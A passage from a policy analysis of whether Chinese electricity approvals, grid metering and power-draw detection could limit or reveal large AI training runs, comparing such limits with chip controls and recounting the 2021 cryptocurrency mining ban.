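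The best-documented Chinese run is much smaller. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The official run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, excluding earlier research and experiments, and pre-training finished in under two months. At 1.4 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.2, the run used about 4.7 GWh, at an average draw of 3.4 MW. A site of that size running all year would use about 3,700 tce, so a county in Inner Mongolia could approve it.

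Calculating from the model's size and training data gives nearly the same answer. *Dion3* uses a standard rule that estimates pre-training FLOP as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model learns from). V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and about 4.4 GWh. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP for the run.

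DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro still used far less than 10^26 FLOP. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, so the same rule gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That would take about 13 GWh on the example's chips, or 18 GWh on chips needing 40% more. The paper's pre-training section gives no chip count or chip-hours to check this against. The rule also leaves out the later stages of training, so the total was higher.

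| Run | FLOP | Energy on the example's chips | Days at a 100 MW site | Days on chips needing 40% more energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 GWh | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pre-training | 9.7 × 10^24 | 13 GWh | 5 | 8 |
| The worked example | 10^26 | 133 GWh | 56 | 78 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 667 GWh | 278 | 389 |
| Five times Grok 4 (hypothetical) | 2.5 × 10^27 | 3,333 GWh | 1,389 | 1,944 |

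The figure for Grok 4, a later xAI model, comes from Epoch AI, which calls the model's training run the largest known. Companies often don't publish the size of their runs, so there may be larger ones.

An electricity limit that blocked a run of 10^26 FLOP could still allow capable models. It would not have stopped V4-Pro, whose pre-training would have occupied a 100 MW site for about a week. DeepSeek judged that the model trailed the best American models on reasoning by roughly three to six months. Epoch AI makes a similar point about developers with little computing, noting that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

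Existing limits are also too loose to catch a run of that size. Officials tolerate a 10% overrun, which for a 100 MW site is about 88 GWh a year, more than six times the electricity needed for V4-Pro's pre-training.

Raising the price of electricity would not do much to limit a large run either. At 0.4 yuan per kWh, the example run's electricity would cost about 53 million yuan, or $7.5 million. Renting 33,000 chips for 100 days at the $2 per chip-hour DeepSeek assumed for V3 would cost about $159 million, so doubling the electricity price would add less than 5% to the cost of the run.

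### Why a limit on a site is not a limit on a run

Running the formula backward gives the most computing a site can do under a power limit. At a PUE of 1.2, a site limited to 100 MW has 83 MW for its chips. That is enough for about 59,500 chips, which together perform 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. This is more than the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and one province could approve the site without the NDRC. If the chips needed 40% more energy for the same computing, the yearly total would be 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

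Officials could instead set the limit at 15 MW, which would keep a year's computing to about 10^26 FLOP, but the company could run for longer. At 10 MW the example run would take about a year and a half. That might be too slow to be commercially useful, though a government project might accept it. A power limit therefore sets a minimum duration for the run, and its effect depends on how long the developer is willing to wait.

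A company can also free up power for training by cutting back other work. A 300 MW site that mostly serves users could train the example model by diverting less than a fifth of its power for 100 days, without drawing more electricity. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases its finding on an analysis that includes the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, so a lab could probably postpone experiments to make room for a larger final run. Moving chips from inference to training may be harder in China if companies use domestic chips for one and Nvidia chips for the other.

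More efficient chips also loosen the limit. If a site replaced chips that achieve 60% of the H100's computing per watt with H100s, it could do 67% more computing on the same power. The approval might not change, since energy use would be the same.

Some developers already have access to sites far above these limits. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has operating chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. At the example's 35% of peak speed, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 41 days, or between three weeks and three months across that range. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that Z.ai has finished building a 1 GW data center with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. If the site had enough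 chips to draw its full 1 GW, it could finish the run in about eight days, even if it used 40% more energy per operation.

A training run can also be spread across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers work together as one. Without restrictions, they expect large runs to take place in a few large data centers, but a limit would give developers a reason to spread them out. Approvals apply to individual sites, and one company may use many. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data center capacity and rents nearly all the capacity it uses. The landlord applies for the energy approval, so officials would have to add up ByteDance's use across many landlords' files.

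Some of the computing is outside China, where no Chinese grid company or energy reviewer controls the electricity. By the same estimates, the largest Chinese technology companies will lease close to 4 GW overseas by 2029, twice the 2026 figure, not counting hundreds of thousands of chips that they rent from Western cloud companies.

### The best case for electricity

The case for electricity controls is strongest for the largest runs. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If this growth continued and chips did not improve, a run five times the size of Grok 4's would need 3.3 TWh, or about 1.4 GW for 100 days. A developer confined to one 100 MW site would need almost four years. Refusing to approve electricity for a few gigawatt-scale campuses could slow the next increase in scale, especially if spreading a run over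 many sites remained difficult.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that policymakers focus on compute because they can detect it, deny access to it and measure it, which is much harder with data or algorithms. Electricity shares these properties to some extent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) argues that the energy reaching a data center can be converted into a reasonable estimate of its FLOP, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations.

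China also has the approvals, meters and remote switches in place. Counters built into the chips would be more precise, but Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. A power limit applies to every chip on a site, including smuggled ones and old ones that no registry covers.

These advantages would matter more if officials moved beyond site-by-site limits. They could set a national ceiling on electricity for computing, or require companies to declare their workloads as a condition of every approval.

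#### A ceiling on total computing

A national ceiling would stop a company from getting around a limit by using several sites in China. It would also reward efficiency, and officials know how to divide a national total among provinces.

A ceiling on total electricity use would be a poor way to cap a single large run because computing centers use so much electricity overall. One percent of the 170 TWh they used in 2025 is enough for about a dozen runs of 10^26 FLOP on the example's chips. Even if Beijing set the 2030 ceiling at 400 TWh, half of what the NEA expects, that would be enough for 3,000 such runs.

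A ceiling would therefore prevent a run only if the developer valued other uses of the electricity more. Companies short of power would probably give up their least valuable computing first, which is unlikely to include an ambitious AI developer's next flagship model. Smaller firms and ordinary cloud customers would lose computing capacity before that model did. Officials could instead set a separate, much lower ceiling for training, but then they would need a way to distinguish training from other computing.

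Beijing would also have to impose the ceiling while electricity was plentiful. Goldman Sachs estimates that China will have about 400 GW of spare power capacity by 2030, three times what the world's data centers will need, according to Fortune (2026). Everlyn and colleagues describe Chinese developers as largely free of power constraints and able to deliver 100 MW sites in under 12 months. With no shortage to help limit use, Beijing would have to enforce the ceiling on companies and local governments that could see the unused supply.

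#### A declaration attached to approval

Alternatively, officials could require each applicant to declare how many chips it will install, of what type, who will use them and how large a run they may perform. Exceeding the declared size would breach the approval, and officials could halt operations as they can for other breaches. This would be a small administrative change, because MIIT's inspection form already covers whether a site's servers do training or inference.

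The United States tried something similar in 2023, when an executive order required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast networking. A cluster at that threshold would have about 101,000 chips and draw about 170 MW, based on the H100's peak speed and the example's power figures. The order was revoked in January 2025. Ansari argues that it showed such reporting is administratively feasible, but nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to evade the rule. Cloud companies do keep useful billing records, including chip-hours and the type of chip each customer uses.

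Electricity use can help check part of a company's declaration. If the company declares 10,000 chips and the site draws 56 MW, the declaration is probably false, since 10,000 of the chips in this example would draw about 17 MW. If it declares 33,000 chips for inference (answering users' requests), the meter total would be consistent with that, but also with training.

Scher and Thiergart describe a more thorough method called compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips did, and outside verifiers confirm parts of it, for example by running some of the declared work again. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. Applied to electricity, the same logic gives the share of a site's energy use that verifiers would have to account for:

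| Site, at full power all year | Yearly energy | Share to verify to rule out 10^26 FLOP | Share to verify to rule out 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 876 GWh | 85% | 98.5% |
| 300 MW | 2,628 GWh | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1 GW | 8,760 GWh | 98.5% | 99.85% |

The 10^25 column matters because the EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained above that level pose systemic risk. Verifying 85% of the work at a single 100 MW site seems achievable for a government with access to the operator's records. Verifying the shares needed at a gigawatt site is much less realistic, and more efficient chips would raise all the required shares. Small amounts of unexplained computing at many sites could also add up to a large run.

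The energy reviewers would be poorly suited to this work because they assess a project before construction, while a company may choose its training runs years later. Officials would need annual declarations and staff who understand AI workloads, and the electricity approval would then mainly be a way to enforce a separate licensing system.

### How limits on chips compare

Limiting chips controls computing more directly than limiting electricity. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centers, because chips are closer to the activity governments want to regulate and few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten add that chip tracking remains more effective as the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls. A registry can track each chip individually, while small sites become hard to tell apart from ordinary buildings.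 For example, a registry could have listed all 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3, which drew too little power to stand out on the grid.

A chip limit can account for performance, so that one advanced chip counts as much as several older ones. But a limit in megawatts allows more computing with every new generation of chips.

Chips are also scarcer than electricity in China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with roughly 1/25 of the total computing capacity of Nvidia's output. Huawei's latest chip has about half the H100's performance, so the year's production is equivalent to very roughly 750,000 H100s. Even if these chips used 40% more energy per operation than in the worked example, they would draw only about 1.8 GW in total. A power limit would have to cut the power available to China's 24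 GW of data centers very sharply before it restricted AI more than Huawei's chip production does.

The shortage seems likely to last. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips depend on, as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. Huawei has also shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeds supply (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* cites a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. If those are equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, DeepSeek would need 11 months to perform 10^26 FLOP on them, but only about a month to repeat V4-Pro's pre-training.

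That last figure shows that chip limits share a weakness with power limits, since a developer with fewer chips can run them for longer. A cap on new production would also do little about chips already in use. Cottier and Bye put Huawei's sales of the Ascend 910C alone at 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

Measuring electricity use could still be useful within a system based on chips. In the arrangement that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, inspectors know where every chip is. Wherever they can't verify what the chips are doing, the operator switches them off and inspectors keep confirming that they stay off. A power meter is well suited to confirming this, because the reading will fall almost to zero if the operator has really shut down 33,000 chips that used to draw 56 MW.

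## Can electricity data reveal a large training run?

China's electricity data can show that a data center is drawing enough power for a large training run, and when it started doing so, but not whether the site is training a model. Officials would need much more frequent readings to determine that, and they still couldn't tell how large a run was without checking the company's records.

### What officials already collect

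The grid company's billing meter records how much energy a site takes from the public grid. Billing requires only totals over minutes or longer, so the meter doesn't have to record second-to-second changes in load.

The government also has an online monitoring system for large energy users. Under the State Council's *Action plan for peaking carbon emissions before 2030* (2021), every data center that uses more than 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, an average power draw of about 9.3 MW, has to join it. The *Action Plan* also calls for audits of how these sites measure their energy use. *State Council unveils carbon peak pathway* (Hou, 2026) reports that a successor plan came out in July 2026 with its own section on computing infrastructure, so the requirements may have changed.

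Shaanxi province's trial *Data Collection Guide* (2020) covers companies on the province's list of key energy users. The threshold for the list is 3,000 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) a year, or about 2.8 MW of continuous power. A site just big enough for DeepSeek-V3's training run would exceed that threshold if it operated all year.

The company's meters send readings to an on-site computer. A one-way device passes them to a second computer, which uploads them to the provincial platform once a day, and the province forwards them to a national platform. The standard interval between readings is 15 minutes, though a company that has trouble meeting it can use 30 minutes or an hour. Each electricity reading gives the energy used in that interval to the nearest kilowatt-hour. A 100 MW site uses 25,000 kWh in 15 minutes, so the totals are very precise.

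The reporting system is less useful against a company that wants to hide something, because the company builds its own part of the system and can type in figures that it can't yet collect automatically. The company also signs a promise to take responsibility for anything false or concealed. This arrangement is probably good enough for energy statistics, but a suspicious inspector would prefer the grid company's meter, which the data center doesn't control. Reports are also filed by legal entity, so a tenant's electricity use would probably appear under the landlord's name.

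Shanghai subsidizes more detailed metering. Under rules that three city agencies issued in February 2023, a data center can get help with metering costs if it connects all its main meters, at least 95% of its second-level meters and at least 80% of its third-level meters. The lower-level meters usually cover parts of a site and major pieces of equipment, so officials might be able to separate the servers' electricity use from the cooling system's. The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *Notice on Key Energy Metering Work in 2022* (2022) ordered metering audits of data centers and instructed district officials to report companies that failed to upload their data, so that energy-saving authorities could order corrections or impose penalties. The national *Special Action Plan* has since instructed market regulators across the country to audit metering at data centers on the key-user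 lists.

MIIT's inspection form collects the company's own account of what its servers do, which electricity meters can't provide. In September 2026 People's Daily reported that a separate system, the China Computing Power Platform, had achieved unified management and monitoring of computing capacity across the country. If the platform collects data on individual jobs, it would be more useful for detecting training runs than any electricity meter. But "monitoring" could mean only tracking how much capacity exists and how busy it is.

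Grid operators can't tell from their meters and substations what a data center's servers are doing. Yicai Global reports that data centers use more than 10% of the electricity in northern Hebei, where the State Grid engineer Wang Zesen works. Wang thinks nobody has yet settled how grid operators, regulators and the companies investing in computing should share information about workloads.

### What a 15-minute reading can show

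A meter that records every 15 minutes produces 96 readings a day. Suppose a company starts the example run of 10^26 FLOP at a site with little other activity. The load rises by about 56 MW, adding 14,000 kWh to each reading, and stays there for 100 days. An official could see from the record when the run started, how long it lasted and how much energy it used.

A small run would be much harder to notice. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kWh a day. That is an average of 150 kW, too little to stand out from the normal variation in a large site's power use.

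A large, steady load doesn't prove that a company is training AI. Ansari points out that climate simulations, molecular modeling and financial modeling can look similar. A large inference job that works through a backlog of documents instead of answering users can also look similar. And a company that makes room for training by cutting back other work may hardly change its total load.

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for training. Later that year, researchers produced the first estimates, using readings taken many times more often than those in China's monitoring system.

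### The rhythm of a training run

Training a large model consists of many thousands of nearly identical steps. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange results so that they all apply the same update. They draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they communicate. No chip can begin the next step until the slowest one has finished, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together.

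*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model based on published measurements, in which a training run takes between 0.5 and 1.5 steps per second. Computing fills 55% to 80% of each step, and power falls by around 30% during the rest. In the 56 MW example, the site's load would drop by very roughly 15 MW and recover about once a second. Grid engineers already consider such swings a nuisance.

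Power draw also fluctuates during inference, sometimes by more than it does in training, but the fluctuations don't repeat at a steady rate. Requests arrive at irregular times and need answers of different lengths, so the group of requests a chip is handling changes constantly.

A meter can pick up the rhythm only if it takes readings often enough and doesn't average them over too long a period. For a swing that repeats *f* times a second and a meter that averages over *t* seconds, the share of the swing left in the readings is:

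share remaining = |sin(π × f × t) ÷ (π × f × t)|

If a training run completes one step per second, its power draw rises and falls once per second. A meter that averages over half a second records 64% of that swing. A meter that averages over a full second records none of it, because every reading covers one complete rise and fall. A 15-minute average covers about 900 steps and records less than 0.1% of the swing.

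### How fast a meter has to read

Kimpson and colleagues simulated five-minute power recordings from two kinds of site. In one, a single training run used 90% of the peak power available for AI, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model.) In the other, inference replaced the main run.

Their program divides each recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power swings at frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. The method comes from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, which also require following a faint, drifting signal.

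The pace of a real training run drifts because chips overheat and network links slow down, and a program has to follow that drift to detect runs reliably. A simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency found 98% of the simulated runs when their pace was steady but only 23% when it varied moderately. The tracking program found all of them at that moderate level of variation and 96% when the pace varied most. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the recordings without a large training run would trigger it.

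The results depended heavily on the meter:

| Simulated meter | Training runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2 or more readings a second, with no averaging | Nearly all |
| 1 reading a second, with no averaging | 33% |
| 1 reading every 2 seconds, with no averaging | No better than chance |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over half a second | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over a full second | 32% |

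Some meters filter out fast changes before recording, and these would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of frequencies.

This method takes two readings a second, or 1,800 in 15 minutes, while China's online monitoring system takes one. That reading is an average over the whole 15 minutes, so no software can recover the rhythm of the training steps from it. More than a year of such readings would show the run's energy use very accurately but not its steps.

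### What an alarm would prove

If officials checked every five minutes, or 288 times a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at each innocent site. Across the 307 data centers that the grid company tracks in Guangdong, that would be almost 900 a day.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a slower method that adds up the evidence from many five-minute periods before flagging a site. It wrongly flagged three out of 2,000 simulated innocent sites in a day of monitoring. At that rate, officials in Guangdong would expect to accuse fewer than one innocent site. They could also keep watching without greatly raising the total risk of a false accusation, as long as false alarms at different times are independent.

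The main weakness is that all these recordings are simulated. Published measurements reasonably support the training side of the model, but Kimpson and colleagues couldn't test it against recordings from whole facilities, which companies keep private. They designed the inference side themselves from descriptions of how the software works, and haven't checked it against real measurements. They also assume that a building's electrical equipment passes the rhythm on to the meter more or less intact. They plan to measure a real multi-chip training run with an external meter, which would resolve some of these uncertainties.

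The program detects a steady, repeating load, which at a real site could also come from a scientific calculation or from inference done in large batches. Kimpson and colleagues found that one chip's power-management system produced a regular pulse. An inspector could list the harmless rhythms at each site, but would need access to the equipment.

Operators can also disguise training. The most effective disguise in the study went undetected in 13% of day-long simulated runs, but in small experiments it required almost twice as much computing to reach the same result.

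A more basic limitation in China is that the method suits sites whose operators say they do only inference, where any sign of training is suspicious. Many Chinese data centers train models openly, so officials would learn nothing new from an alarm at one of them. They would want to know the size of the run, but a run one-thirtieth the size of the 10^26 FLOP example can have the same rhythm in its power use, and permitted fine-tuning can also trigger the alarm.

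If the operator is honest, officials can estimate the size of a training run from the energy used, with an error of perhaps a factor of two. Experiments on individual chips show that the estimate becomes much less reliable if the operator is dishonest.

### Probes on individual chips

An inspector with access to the servers could measure the chips' supply current directly. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around one of the cables that supply an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. This data was measured on real hardware, unlike the simulated data for whole facilities.

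Kimpson and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which software learned to recognize training from labeled examples, with accuracies of 97% and 98%. Their own software instead learned only from recordings of permitted activity (reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle) and flagged anything different, so it didn't need examples of every kind of forbidden work.

The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise. In a separate test, Kimpson placed 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among the permitted work. The software detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, while the chip was idle.

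These are very good results, but they come from one chip running a model with 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. The method would also be hard to scale up. If each chip in a cluster of 33,000 set off a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 90,000 false alarms a day.

Inspectors could monitor a random sample of chips instead. If a company were using a tenth of its chips for undeclared training, a sample of 50 would include at least one of those chips 99.5% of the time. Monitoring it would also produce well over 100 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need a second test to sort through them. The sample would work only if the company couldn't predict or influence which chips the inspectors chose.

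The check also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the software raised the alarm during almost all of the idle time that followed, which an inspector would quickly notice. Other faults in the recording made the software miss training without raising any alarm, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely rather than accept one from the company.

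### How much computing a meter can rule out

A limit on training runs requires a different measurement, the total amount of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much undeclared work a chip could have done without contradicting its power record. They express the answer as a ratio:

ratio = most undeclared computing that fits the power record ÷ most computing the chip could do in that time

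A ratio of 0 would mean that the meter readings rule out all undeclared work. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chip could have done as much undeclared work as it can do at full speed over the whole period without contradicting the readings. The ratio can be greater than 1 because the denominator counts operations in the number format that the company declared, and undeclared work could use a format that the chip handles faster.

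The ratio is large because some operations use much more energy than others. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of the difference comes from the number format, but the data being processed also matter. Within the common 16-bit format, energy use ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation.

Suppose a company declares 100 operations in that format and the meter records 219 picojoules. The declared work may have used all of that energy, or only 110 picojoules, which would leave enough for about 140 more low-energy operations. The meter reading would be the same in both cases. The electricity the chip uses for things other than computing also varies, which adds more uncertainty.

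An electricity meter on its own is a weak check. With only the power record and a check that the company used the declared format, the worst-case ratio is 1.16, a theoretical upper limit that real workloads may not be able to reach. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of real jobs that used the same total energy, with undeclared work in one job of each pair, and showed that the true worst-case ratio is at least 0.41.

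Knowing more about the work reduces the ratio. Each row below keeps the conditions in the rows above it:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| The power record, and that the declared work used the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The declared work's real energy cost, from running it again on similar chips at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Any undeclared work costs at least as much energy per operation as the AI model layers in the tests | 0.071 |
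| The chip was in use throughout, so its power apart from computing varied less | 0.059 |

Running the declared work again lowers the ratio to 0.34, and reaching 0.059 also requires two assumptions about what the chip was doing. Inspectors can't yet achieve even 0.34 in practice, because a chip uses more energy per operation at higher clock speeds and no current method lets an outside inspector reliably confirm the speed. Without that confirmation, running the work again leaves the ratio at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might eventually detect the clock speed.

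The study covers individual chips of one type and gives no figure for a whole data center. As a rough illustration, the 100 MW site in the earlier calculation has about 59,500 chips, which could perform 1.9 × 10^27 operations in a year at peak speed. If a ratio of 0.059 held for the whole site, about 1.1 × 10^26 operations would be unaccounted for, slightly more than the example run. So even with everything in the table in place, a power record might not rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP at a single large site.

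These worst cases involve a company that goes to great lengths to deceive inspectors. Officials can still use electricity records to catch careless false declarations, which may be useful for most domestic regulation, where companies caught lying risk losing their permits.

### From billing to monitoring

The easiest improvement would be faster meters. To detect the rhythm of training, a meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The amount of data wouldn't be a problem. Two readings a second come to 172,800 a day, or about 1.4 MB at eight bytes each, so all 307 sites in Guangdong would produce less than half a gigabyte a day.

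The grid company would have to own and seal the meters, because data centers control their own part of the present system. It already has a reason to want them, because it must manage the swings in demand, and it is installing load control devices at large customers' sites anyway. Grid engineers also already use instruments called phasor measurement units, which take dozens of readings a second, mostly at power stations and major substations. If one of them covers a line that supplies a large data center, the grid company may already have recordings of training runs that nobody has examined for this purpose.

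Inspectors would then need to visit each site to record its power use when they knew nobody was training, identify regular power patterns that have harmless causes, and check how clearly the training signal shows up at the meter. They would also need new experiments to measure how much energy Chinese chips use per operation. The three 2026 studies measured Nvidia chips or simulated generic ones, while new Chinese data centers increasingly use chips from Huawei and other domestic makers.

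Declarations would have to be more detailed and more frequent than the ones on MIIT's form. A useful one would list each large job, its start and end times, the chips it ran on and the number format it used. The company running the job would need to submit it, and that company is often a tenant of the one that holds the energy approval.

| Data or access | Status in China | What officials could learn |
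|---|---|---|
| Energy use every 15 minutes to an hour | Part of the online monitoring system | Size, start and duration of a steady load |
| Yearly account of what the servers do | Part of MIIT's inspections | What the company says it does |
| At least two readings a second | Would need new rules and probably new meters | Whether a synchronized job is probably running |
| Sensors on a random sample of chips | Would need access to the servers | Whether those chips are doing only the declared work |
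| Running declared jobs again | Would need the company's code, data and similar chips | A tighter limit on undeclared computing |

Officials could start with the 42 clusters of the 10,000-chip class. Fitting fast meters to all of them would be a minor job for companies as large as State Grid and China Southern. Rerunning declared jobs would be much harder, because inspectors would need their own scarce AI chips and access to the code and data that AI companies protect most carefully. Companies would have good reason to resist unless the law required them to cooperate.

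## Has China used electricity to control computing before, and would it do so to restrain AI?

China has used electricity policy to steer computing at least three times since 2021. Officials cut off power to cryptocurrency miners, discouraged data centers from buying an American AI chip on efficiency grounds, and offered cheaper electricity to data centers that use Chinese chips. The mining ban showed that the state can shut down several gigawatts of computing within months. But Chinese leaders saw little value in mining, and they want much more AI computing. They seem unlikely to use electricity to restrain AI training unless their view of AI changes.

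### The 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle. The first to solve it adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and earns new coins. The machines repeat one calculation day and night, and a miner's income depends on its share of the network's total computing speed, called the hash rate. A large mine looks much like an AI training site to a power company, because both are buildings full of computers that steadily draw a lot of power.

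In April 2021 China had about 46% of the world's Bitcoin hash rate. China Services Info's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* cites a University of Cambridge estimate that Bitcoin used about 121 TWh a year worldwide, though Cambridge later put the 2021 figure at 89 TWh. These figures imply that Chinese miners used 41 to 56 TWh a year, an average draw of about 5 to 6 GW, or between a quarter and a third of what all of China's computing centers drew in 2025.

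Inner Mongolia acted early against cryptocurrency mining to meet its dual-control energy targets. On March 9, 2021, three regional agencies issued final energy-saving measures that required mines to close by April and ended approvals for new ones. The region had about 8% of the global hash rate, which implies that its miners used roughly 7 to 10 TWh a year, or 0.9 to 1.2 million tce. Closing them would save energy equal to between a sixth and a quarter of the 5 million tce by which the region planned to let its energy use grow that year.

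In May a State Council committee on financial stability promised a national crackdown, and authorities in parts of Sichuan, a province with cheap hydropower, ordered miners to remove their machines. In the Cambridge data, China's share of the hash rate was zero in July and August. *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) reports that the United States had 35.4% by the end of August, more than double its share in April.

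Most of the shutdown therefore came before the detailed national rules. On September 3, 2021, the NDRC and ten other agencies issued a notice that banned new mines and required existing ones to close in an orderly way. It worked largely through electricity:

- Provinces had to search big-data and high-tech parks for miners and make sure nobody was supplying them with power illegally.
- New applications for power needed a strict check, so that none of the supply went to mining.
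- Generators could no longer sell electricity to miners, according to China's State Council, and local governments' compliance counted in their energy-saving assessments.
- Mines that were still closing down had to pay at least 0.3 yuan more per kWh. Inner Mongolia charged an extra 1 yuan and Sichuan an extra 2 yuan, in places where commercial power normally cost 0.6 to 0.8 yuan.

Sichuan's surcharge raised a miner's electricity price to nearly four times the normal level, and electricity is the main running cost of a mine. The surcharge would affect an AI developer much less. An extra 2 yuan per kWh would add about 266 million yuan ($38 million) to the example run of 10^26 FLOP, less than a quarter of what renting the chips would cost.

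The NDRC also added mining to the "eliminated" category of its industrial catalogue, which covers encouraged, restricted and eliminated industries. Investors may not put money into eliminated industries, and banks must recover their loans to them. Courts refused to enforce mining contracts. After one case, a Beijing court contacted planners in Sichuan, and the mines involved were soon taken down. A commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu explained the ban as a way to direct electricity to the real economy and prevent shortages from causing job losses.

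Beijing banned a whole category of computing through an administrative notice, which ranks below a law and even below a ministry's formal rules. It probably wouldn't need new legislation to restrict large training runs either.

### Telling miners from data centers

The NDRC wanted to remove mining without harming cloud computing and big data, which the notice treated as legitimate industries. That was difficult because some miners operated as data centers, so officials had to distinguish between uses of servers at sites with similar electricity loads. Making that distinction is also the main problem in monitoring AI training.

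In 2022 Shanghai's economy and planning commissions made data center operators responsible for cryptocurrency mining by their customers as well as their own. Operators had to check their sites, stop any mining, and sign a pledge by June 25, which the city entered in its public credit system. Those that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and credit penalties, and the commissions said they would keep monitoring for mining.

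A similar pledge would suit AI fairly well. Operators could promise that no customer would carry out a training run above a set size without permission, which would give them a reason to find out what their customers were doing. The pledge would still depend on honesty. Mining was also simpler to ban because any amount of it was illegal. A limit on training would leave most training legal, so operators would have to measure training runs as well as recognize them.

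### How much mining came back

| Date | China's share of Bitcoin's hash rate | Data |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | About 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| End of October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |

In January 2022 only the United States, with 37.8%, had a larger share of Bitcoin mining than China, according to Forkast's *China banned Bitcoin mining and became world’s No.2 Bitcoin miner*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes China's recovery to a sudden increase in covert operations after the ban. Chinese mining is unlikely to have grown from nothing to a fifth of the world total in five months, so some miners probably never stopped, and the reported share of zero was probably too low.

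The two organizations measure mining differently, so the drop from 21.1% to 14% may not be real. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reports that the 14% share still put China in third place, and cites fast-growing sales in China by the mining equipment maker Canaan. Because the global hash rate had grown about sixfold since April 2021, China's smaller share in 2025 probably represented more computing than its 46% share before the ban, although newer machines use much less electricity for the same work.

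The ban worked quickly because almost nobody in government had a reason to defend mining. Mining used scarce power, employed few people and worried financial regulators, and closing mines helped provinces meet energy targets on which their leaders' careers depended. By 2025 some of those conditions had changed, and miners were taking advantage of cheap electricity and a data center boom in energy-rich provinces, some of which had built more data center capacity than they could fill.

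Mining's comeback is a bad sign for any limit on small training runs, but less so for limits on very large ones. Each mining machine works independently, so an owner can spread thousands of them over many sites. The example run needs about 33,000 chips that constantly exchange results, which is much easier to do in one place. But a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's draws only 3.4 MW, and inspectors who missed gigawatts of mining would probably miss it.

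### The efficiency rule that Nvidia's chip failed

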